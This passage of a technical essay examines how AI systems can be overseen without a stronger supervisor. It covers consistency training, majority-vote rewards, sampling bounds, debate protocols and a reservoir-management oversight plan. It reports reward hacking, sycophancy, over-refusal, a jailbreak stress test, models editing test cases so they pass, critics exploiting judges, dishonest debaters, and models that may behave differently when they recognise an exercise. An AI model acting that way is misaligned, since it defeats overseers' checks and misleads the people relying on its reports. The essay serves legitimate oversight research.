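| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 89.2%, 86.7% | 90.3%, 89.1%, 87.8% |

The four Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points, and Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, improved less. Knowledge scores never fell by more than 2.5 points. Using the model's own answers as targets helped preserve its knowledge. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, its knowledge score fell to 66.4%.

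But the model's own answer is a good target only if the model answers well when nothing in the prompt biases it. If it answers even then that Sydney is the capital of Australia, BCT trains it to keep saying so. The training prompts also relied on some outside evidence, because the user in them always suggested a wrong answer, and someone had to know it was wrong. A model that learns to ignore every suggestion will also ignore correct ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) raises this concern in its title.

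Irpan and colleagues tried the same methods on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. They kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, so human judgement determined which behaviour was the target. Without such filtering, they note, the same training could make a model consistently unsafe. BCT cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set. It also reduced the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that Gemini answered, from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set, which is a mild form of the excessive caution that Pres and colleagues warn about.

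### When the stable behaviour is the bad one

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, started from models that behave badly. They ran 602 experiments with seven consistency methods on 108 such models, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the experiments had three steps:

1. Train an open model until it shows a known fault.
2. Have it answer new prompts and choose or improve its answers with a consistency method, such as keeping the most confident of three answers or revising a first draft.
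3. Train it on the resulting answers and measure how often the fault appears, compared with before.

Two of the seven methods, BCT and ACT, used pairs of prompts instead of the second step. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often each fault appeared over 20 runs for each combination.

| Fault | Example | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Writing code that only works on the known test cases | −48.5 | −55.2 |
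| Emergent misalignment | Harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on one kind of bad advice | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | Judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions "ambiance" | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong arithmetic | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in sycophancy is clear for ACT, which reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. The increase is less certain for BCT, which reduced sycophancy in 7.

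Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens whatever behaviour is already stable. To test this explanation, they compared a small and a large Llama model's answers to the same prompts in the second step. The answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The explanation is plausible, but a difference between two models is only an indirect measure of how stable one model's behaviour is, and four faults are too few to establish a rule.

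In another experiment, Africa and Mani trained each model on one plain answer it had written to each prompt, without selecting or revising anything for consistency. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, and sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7). When the models revised their drafts first, sycophancy rose by 7.8 points. So part of the improvement in reward hacking seems to come from training on new text of any kind, while the increase in sycophancy depends on the selection or revision. Africa and Mani consider the shift to new text the main cause of the effects overall.

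On sycophancy, the two papers appear to contradict each other, since the same two methods reduced it in one and increased it in the other. Let w be the share of bad answers to wrapped prompts and c the share to clean prompts. If BCT works perfectly, the model answers wrapped prompts as it used to answer clean ones, so

change in bad answers = c − w.

If w is 40%, training helps when c is 10% and does harm when c is 60%. The two results are compatible because the models differed. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which seldom flatter anyone unprompted. Africa and Mani first trained theirs to be sycophantic, and they report that the answers were often sycophantic even on clean prompts.

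There is still dispute about which case a developer is likely to face. Consistency training left sycophancy almost unchanged on average (−0.2 points) in the Llama models that had ordinary training as assistants before the researchers added the fault, but raised it by 19.8 points in those that had only learned to predict text. This suggests developers should correct such faults before training for consistency.

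### Rewarding the majority answer

Repeated sampling can also supply the reward directly. The model answers a problem many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way. At its best, the model had about doubled its accuracy on new competition problems, and early in training it improved as fast as it did when rewarded for correct answers. Such gains are common, and in *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) report an average gain of 20.4 percentage points across 42 model-benchmark pairs.

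On the largest training set, of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree.

Better settings delay the collapse without preventing it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) varied the training settings for five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. The paper also shows why a wrong majority perpetuates itself. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β set the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training against that majority ran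 to completion, the new probability would be

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, 93% and 97%. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so as long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100% even if it is wrong.

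When a model is wrong more often than right on a question with two possible answers, taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time, a bound in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implies that the majority is right with probability at most 28% for 64 samples and at most 0.2% for 320. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with problem difficulty.

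Average accuracy can rise even when a model gets worse on many problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while training three models. Accuracy dropped on 21.6% of the problems, and the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse on more than half the problems in one benchmark, although its average score there rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems it ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first, but almost none by the last third of training.

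The best argument for majority rewards is that a model doesn't learn each problem separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the changes to a model's parameters that majority answers and correct answers would produce. For all five models tested, the two changes pointed in the same direction on average. Wrong majorities change the model in different directions, so their effects largely cancel over many problems, while the effects of correct answers add up.

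To check this, they replaced some correct labels with wrong ones and measured the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced it to 0.29. The damage therefore depends much more on whether the errors follow a pattern than on how many there are.

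In training with majority rewards, the majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as chance would produce. Correct labels still worked better. After 20 steps, the majority was right on 77.2% of all test problems with majority rewards and on 84.5% with correct labels, up from 74.7%. The runs were too short to show whether the model would later collapse. Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail on widely shared misconceptions, which repeated sampling also misses.

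Some methods prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues got stable training by taking the majority answers from the original model instead of the one being trained. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly separates the reward from the current model and adds a second view of the data. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) rewarded rare answers with a bonus, which kept more correct answers among the samples but made single answers less accurate than with majority rewards alone. They also prove that encouraging variety without favoring any particular answer can't correct a wrong majority.

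### Whether a trained check still counts as evidence

Training a model toward its own majority answer can make it more accurate while making agreement among its answers useless as evidence that they are right. Suppose a model answers questions with five options. On 80% of the questions, it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 20%, it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. It gives each of the other four options 10% of the time. Majority training makes the model give its most common answer every time, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 80%. Its repeated answers to a question then always agree, whether they are right or wrong.

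| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 50% | 80% |
| Two answers match | 40% | 100% |
| A matching answer is right | 72.5% | 80% |

Before training, a match raised the probability that an answer was right from 50% to 72.5%. After training, a match leaves that probability at 80%, but a method that estimates confidence from agreement would report 100%. Training also removed the conflicts that used to show which questions were doubtful.

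Training a model until its statements under pressure match its neutral answers could make it more honest if the training corrects the statements it makes under pressure. But the training could instead change the neutral answers to match the lies, and MASK can't detect those lies because it looks for a mismatch between the two.

Checks that developers hold out of training can restore some of the evidence, and they work best for value stability. If a model keeps its priorities in a fresh random sample of contexts, the sample supports the same bound as it would for a model not trained to be consistent, because the tester only wants to know whether the priorities are stable.

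For accuracy, a different kind of consistency check, held out from training, can catch the crudest ways of becoming consistent. A model that gives the same final answer to every problem passes any test of repeated samples or rewordings, but it fails when asked for a number and then for that number plus one. The forecaster that repaired its forecasts with the negation rule also got worse on the conditional rule. A model that has become consistent in its misconceptions is much harder to catch. Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will carry over to relations it didn't cover. The better it carries over, the more held-out checks a model will pass without knowing any more.

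Developers can also spoil a held-out check without training on it directly. If they train twenty versions of a model and release the one that scores best on the check, they have selected for that score. Lin and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no labels, which is a drop in the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. This share drops before accuracy does, but it also drops when a model settles on correct answers. Their method uses the share to adjust the rewards, so the share is no longer independent of the training.

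Tests of other behaviour can reveal side effects, provided that someone has decided what good behaviour is. Africa and Mani measured how far their models complied with harmful requests, a fault they hadn't trained into them. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs, and the average went from 0.003 to 0.113.

Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of their largest training set, about 174 problems, and used the model's accuracy on them to decide when to stop training. This ended training close to the peak on every other test set, but it required an answer key for the held-out problems.

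## Overseeing a system with no stronger supervisor: adding outside evidence

A small answer key, like the one Shafayat and colleagues used to decide when to stop training, can help a supervisor a lot. How much it helps depends on what else the supervisor knows about the task.

### A million candidates and twenty known values

Suppose a program f reads a string of n zeros and ones and returns a 0 or a 1. The tester knows that the correct function is linear, meaning it returns 1 if the string has an odd number of ones in certain positions and 0 otherwise. The tester doesn't know which positions, and with n = 20 there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of them.

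Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a consistency check for such programs. It adds strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0:

1. Pick two strings x and y at random.
2. Run the program on x, on y and on x + y.
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

A linear function always passes. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove a kind of converse: if a program passes with probability at least 1 − ε, it agrees with some linear function on all but a share ε of the strings. For each set S of positions, let c(S) be the share of strings on which the program agrees with the linear function for S, minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and

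P(pass) = ½ + ½ Σ c(S)³ ≤ ½ + ½ max c(S).

The inequality holds because the sum of the cubes is at most the largest c(S) times the sum of the squares. A pass rate of 1 − ε therefore requires some c(S) of at least 1 − 2ε, so the program disagrees with some linear function on at most a fraction ε of the strings. After 300 passes in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that ε is below about 1%. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) notes that the test also seldom rejects a program that is close to linear.

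The tester can also correct the remaining errors. To find the value of the nearby linear function at x, they pick a random y and compute f(y) + f(x + y). Because y and x + y are each random on their own, the result is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, even if the program always gets x wrong. Resampling a language model can't correct errors this way, because every sample answers the same question.

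But all of the million linear functions pass equally well. A tester can identify the correct one from the true values for the 20 strings that contain a single 1, since each value shows whether one position counts. A tester who has those values doesn't need the program, because they can work out every other answer by addition.

Checking the program takes fewer known answers than finding the function. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so if the program follows the wrong one, a random string with a known answer has a one in two chance of revealing the error. With ten such strings, the chance of missing it is about one in a thousand, even if each string has a thousand positions.

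All of this relies on knowing that the correct function is linear, which the tester can't learn from the program. If the correct function instead returned 1 when most of the digits are 1, a program that computed a linear function would still pass every time.

Some useful calculations are linear, such as checksums, Fourier transforms and multiplication by a fixed matrix. For others, a tester can make up questions whose answers they already know. Blum and Sampath Kannan used this idea in program checkers. Suppose a program says that two networks, G and H, differ in more than the labels on their points. The tester flips a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen network and asks the program whether the result matches G apart from labels. If the networks really differ, a correct program always answers correctly. If they differ only in their labels, the program has to guess which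 one was chosen, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. The tester needs no outside evidence beyond the 20 coin flips and never has to compare the networks.

Whether a drug is safe or a treaty will last doesn't have this kind of structure, as far as anyone knows. A weaker kind may be more common. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider long computations that use many human judgements, for instance on whether each passage of a contract is acceptable. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share ε of those judgements is wrong. A false result then requires more than that share of wrong judgements, and a supervisor needs to check only about 1/ε of them, up to factors that depend on the confidence required. With ε at 5%, a random sample of 59 judgements includes a wrong one at least 95% of the time, however long the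 contract. (The system must also prove that it combined the judgements correctly, which their protocol handles.)

They also cite a proof that no protocol of this type works for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement, as when one bad clause can ruin a contract, the supervisor has to check them all.

### How many answers to check

Without any structure, a supervisor can still measure accuracy by checking a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the accuracy in a sample of n answers is off by t or more:

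P(error of at least t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Estimating to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 labels, whatever the system and whether it has given ten thousand answers or a billion. Narrowing the error to 1 point at the same confidence takes 18,445 labels.

Large gaps between agreement and accuracy take far fewer labels to find. In the earlier example, answers get 95% confidence because repeated samples match, although only 70% are right. A supervisor who checks 20 of them and raises an alarm at four or more errors will catch the problem 89% of the time. If 95% of the answers were right, the alarm would go off less than 2% of the time. Measuring calibration precisely takes more labels because each confidence level needs its own sample, so ten levels at 738 labels each require 7,380.

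Labeling only the answers that failed a consistency check can miss a large share of the errors. Suppose the check flags 10% of the answers and 40% of those are wrong, while 3% of the rest are wrong. The unflagged answers then contain about two fifths of all the errors.

Consistency scores can make random labels go further, through a method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Let Z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let g be a cheap prediction of Z, such as the agreement rate. With L labelled answers and U unlabelled ones, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

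(λ/U) Σ g + (1/L) Σ (Z − λg),

where the first sum covers the unlabelled answers, the second covers the labelled ones, and λ sets how much weight the predictions get.

Suppose λ is 1 and agreement averages 0.90 over 100,000 unlabelled answers. In a random sample of 500 labelled answers, agreement averages 0.88 and 75% are right. Agreement therefore overstates accuracy by 0.13 in the sample, and subtracting this from 0.90 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.77. The estimate is higher than 75% because the sample's lower agreement shows that it was slightly harder than usual. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are badly biased. The labels are essential, though. In all the applications in the original paper, intervals based on the predictions alone missed the true value.

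The number of labels saved depends on the correlation r between the score and correctness. With the best λ and plenty of unlabelled answers, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction r², so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the labels. If training has made a model always repeat its answers, agreement is always 1 and doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Poor predictions can make the intervals wider than they would be with the labels alone, so *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data.

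The same idea works when an AI judge grades the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to correct for the judge's errors and finds that this has the largest advantage over human grading alone when about half the answers are right and the judge is accurate.

### When only the easy cases have labels

These formulas assume that the labelled answers are a random sample, but a supervisor of a superhuman system may be able to label only the easy ones. Suppose people can check only 80% of the questions, and the system is right on 95% of those. Overall accuracy could then be anything from 76% to 96%, and labelling more easy questions would not narrow that range. Prediction-powered inference doesn't help either, because its correction is based on how far agreement overstates accuracy on easy questions, and the gap may be much larger on hard ones.

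A few labels for hard questions reduce the uncertainty more. If the supervisor can obtain correct answers to 50 randomly chosen hard questions, perhaps by waiting or by paying for experiments, it can use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate accuracy on the hard questions to within about 19 points. Hard questions make up a fifth of the total, so their contribution to the uncertainty in overall accuracy falls from 10 points either way to about 4.

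AI judges have the same weakness. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased when a judge performs unevenly across the test. It allows the judge's error rates to differ between groups of answers, but someone still has to find out the rates for each group.

A preference that biases an AI judge on one task may track quality on another. AI judges often prefer longer answers, so developers may want to correct for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this correction helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality. But on a set of news summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to be better, and the method found a smaller share of the best summaries with the correction (0.43) than without it (0.52). The judge's preference for length looks the same in both cases, so developers can tell whether to remove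 it only from the human scores.

### Evidence that needs no cleverer judge

A supervisor can sometimes check a system's work without an expert who is better than the system. For example, a proof checker is a fairly simple program that confirms each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in September 2026 that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, but people can rely on the computer check to accept the theorem without being as good at mathematics as those agents.

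Readers have to understand what the theorem states. It might, for instance, allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and whether infinite speeds can arise without such a force is a different question. A checker accepts a valid proof of either statement, regardless of which one the reader cares about. The same problem arises when developers prove that software is correct. If they require a sorting program to return a list in the right order but forget to require that the list contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement.

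Resolved forecasts also provide evidence that doesn't take expertise to check, since anyone can compare a forecast with the result once an election is over. They can test calibration directly, but only for questions like those that have resolved, which are usually short-term. The outcomes need to be reasonably independent, because one polling error can skew forecasts of 50 races on the same night, and those 50 forecasts may then provide little more evidence than one.

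A supervisor can check some claims by running experiments or code. A program that passes its tests works on the tested inputs, if the system couldn't interfere with the tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI systems that edited the test cases so that they would always pass. The supervisor therefore has to prevent the system from tampering with the tests and other measuring instruments. Some experiments are too slow or dangerous to run.

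People have an authority over values that doesn't depend on being more capable than the system. When a town votes for a park over a car park, its decision is evidence of what the residents want the system to do, not just a guess that a better informed system could correct. The residents may still have chosen based on false information, and they can rule that out only if the system's account of the consequences is accurate and honest. Their choice may also be morally wrong, and the vote can't settle that unless one thinks a fair vote makes a choice right.

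### Turning a conflict into something a person can check

For many important questions, none of this evidence is available, and a person has to judge an argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in short turns before a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. A debate gives each system a reason to show the judge where the other's argument fails, which a mere conflict between two answers does not.

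Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show how little the judge may have to read. The proposer writes down the result of every step in a calculation made of s simple logical operations. The critic points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its inputs, which takes

log₂ s + 3 bits.

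For a calculation with about a million steps (2²⁰), that is 23 bits. The method works because the judge knows the starting values and the rules, which together allow only one consistent record of the calculation. If the final answer is wrong, there must be an inconsistency somewhere. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds it.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports experiments with people in which a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Its simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't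 say which without learning something about the unknown factors.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge. But on the physics questions they studied, they could build dishonest arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. An honest argument may be long too, and a dishonest critic can always insist that it has a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano also describe a form of cross-examination in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent to expose inconsistencies. This stops an opponent from changing its argument, but not from making a consistent argument with a flaw that nobody can find.

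*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution, in which the critic only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Li and colleagues developed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a statistical assumption is justified if most of the relevant papers support it, and a proposer claims that two thirds do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most half the papers support it, so the proposer must have misdescribed at least a sixth of them. A critic who doesn't know where the flaw is can pick one of the supposedly supportive papers at random and find a false claim with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

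If the proposer instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could decide the matter, and the critic might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets the critic object that the argument is too fragile, and the proposer loses. Let ρ measure this fragility. It is 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers and 50 in the example with 50 of 99. The proposer then has to defend the paper that the critic picked in the same way, and so on for d levels, until a person judges one simple claim. Li and colleagues prove that

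P(a wrong answer loses) ≥ ρ^(−d).

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, each round has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer, so catching one with 95% probability takes at most 191 rounds, each with one human judgement. If each claim rests on 99 others, checking every claim would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements. Within this framework, no protocol that uses human judgements only as answers to questions can do substantially better.

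The theorem assumes that those judgements are correct. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims and one lost round is enough to find a proposer dishonest, an honest proposer would be found dishonest 85% of the time over the 191 rounds. The judge's mistakes also affect training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which the best learner makes d mistakes when every verdict is right, but a number proportional to d × k when k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels instead of verdicts, a good method makes only about one extra mistake per wrong label when many labels are wrong.

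Banning fragile arguments also rules out many correct ones. In a proof with a thousand essential steps, a single error invalidates the proof, so ρ is 1,000. A proof checker can verify all the steps if someone can write them formally. But the objection that nobody can locate some flaws still applies to long chains of reasoning in which every step matters and requires human judgement.

### Debate in practice

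The experiments are moderately encouraging for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so the judges were still wrong over 40% of the time. Accuracy didn't improve when a single advocate argued for one of the statements. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and fell from about 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, although that decline could be chance.

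*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests two conditions under which debate helps an AI judge. On programming and logic problems, adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer who has some problems with known answers can test for both conditions before relying on debate.

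Training makes the judge's task harder, because the debaters learn what it will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%.

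The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error. The researchers measured accuracy with an answer key kept out of debate training. A supervisor without that key would have seen the reward rise but missed the loss of accuracy, so debate still needs occasional comparison with known answers.

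### An oversight plan for one system

Suppose a river authority uses a model to manage the reservoirs above several towns. The model predicts water levels better than the authority's engineers, decides how much water to release and reports what it did.

| Property | Internal check | Outside evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Predicted inflow, minus releases and losses, equals the predicted change in stored water | Gauge readings for 738 randomly chosen predictions | Floods larger than any on record |
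| Calibration | The probabilities for different water levels allow no Dutch book | Outcomes of daily forecasts | Events too rare to count |
| Value stability | The same choice between protecting crops and homes, in 3,000 contexts from real use | The regional council's decision on what may change the answer | Emergencies missing from the sample |
| Honesty | Reports to the authority match answers to neutral questions | Gate records that the model can't alter, and faults that engineers plant | Consistent lies about things nobody measures |

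Water doesn't appear or vanish, so the accuracy check uses a rule that engineers can trust. But a model can pass it while overestimating the inflow and the rise in storage by the same amount. Gauge readings reveal that error. If the authority counts a prediction as right when it is within ten centimetres of the reading, 738 random checks estimate the model's accuracy to within 5 percentage points for the period they cover. The model may still be less accurate at high water than on average, so the authority should also draw a separate sample from flood days. For a complicated release plan, a second model can critique the plan and point to one step for an engineer to check.

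The engineers can soon check whether events that daily forecasts give a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, but great floods are too rare to check this way. Suppose the model puts the risk of one at 1% a year and the true risk is 3%. Thirty years without a flood would be weak evidence for the model, because the probability of that is 74% if the risk is 1% and still 40% if it is 3%. Other rivers would supply more cases, but only if they are similar enough. The engineers could also test the model on historical floods, but it may have read about them in training.

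For values, the council has to decide which differences between contexts may change the model's decision. It might allow the size of a harvest to change it, but not the name of the town. If the model then never changes its answer improperly in 3,000 random contexts, the earlier bound of about 0.1% applies to contexts like those, provided the authority hasn't used the 3,000 for training or for choosing between versions of the model. Stable priorities can still be bad, for instance if the model always protects crops at the expense of homes. The council should therefore also review a random sample of the model's decisions and overrule those it rejects.

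Honesty is the hardest property to check. Engineers can use gate records to catch a false report about how much water the model released, but not a false report about what it expects to happen. To test honesty, they can plant a fault in a controlled exercise, making one display show a normal level while other instruments, which the model can read, show the water rising. A model that reports what it knows will mention the rise, while a human simulator will report a normal level. The engineers can tell the two apart because they created the fault, but a model that recognises the exercise may behave differently in a real flood.

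The authority can reduce its dependence on the model where these gaps remain. It can keep some of the reservoirs' capacity empty and set a maximum release that the gates enforce mechanically. These limits work even if the model is wrong or dishonest, whereas an engineer's approval might not if the engineer relies on the model's forecast. However, the empty capacity leaves less water for dry years, and in an extreme flood the right decision might be to release more than the limit allows.
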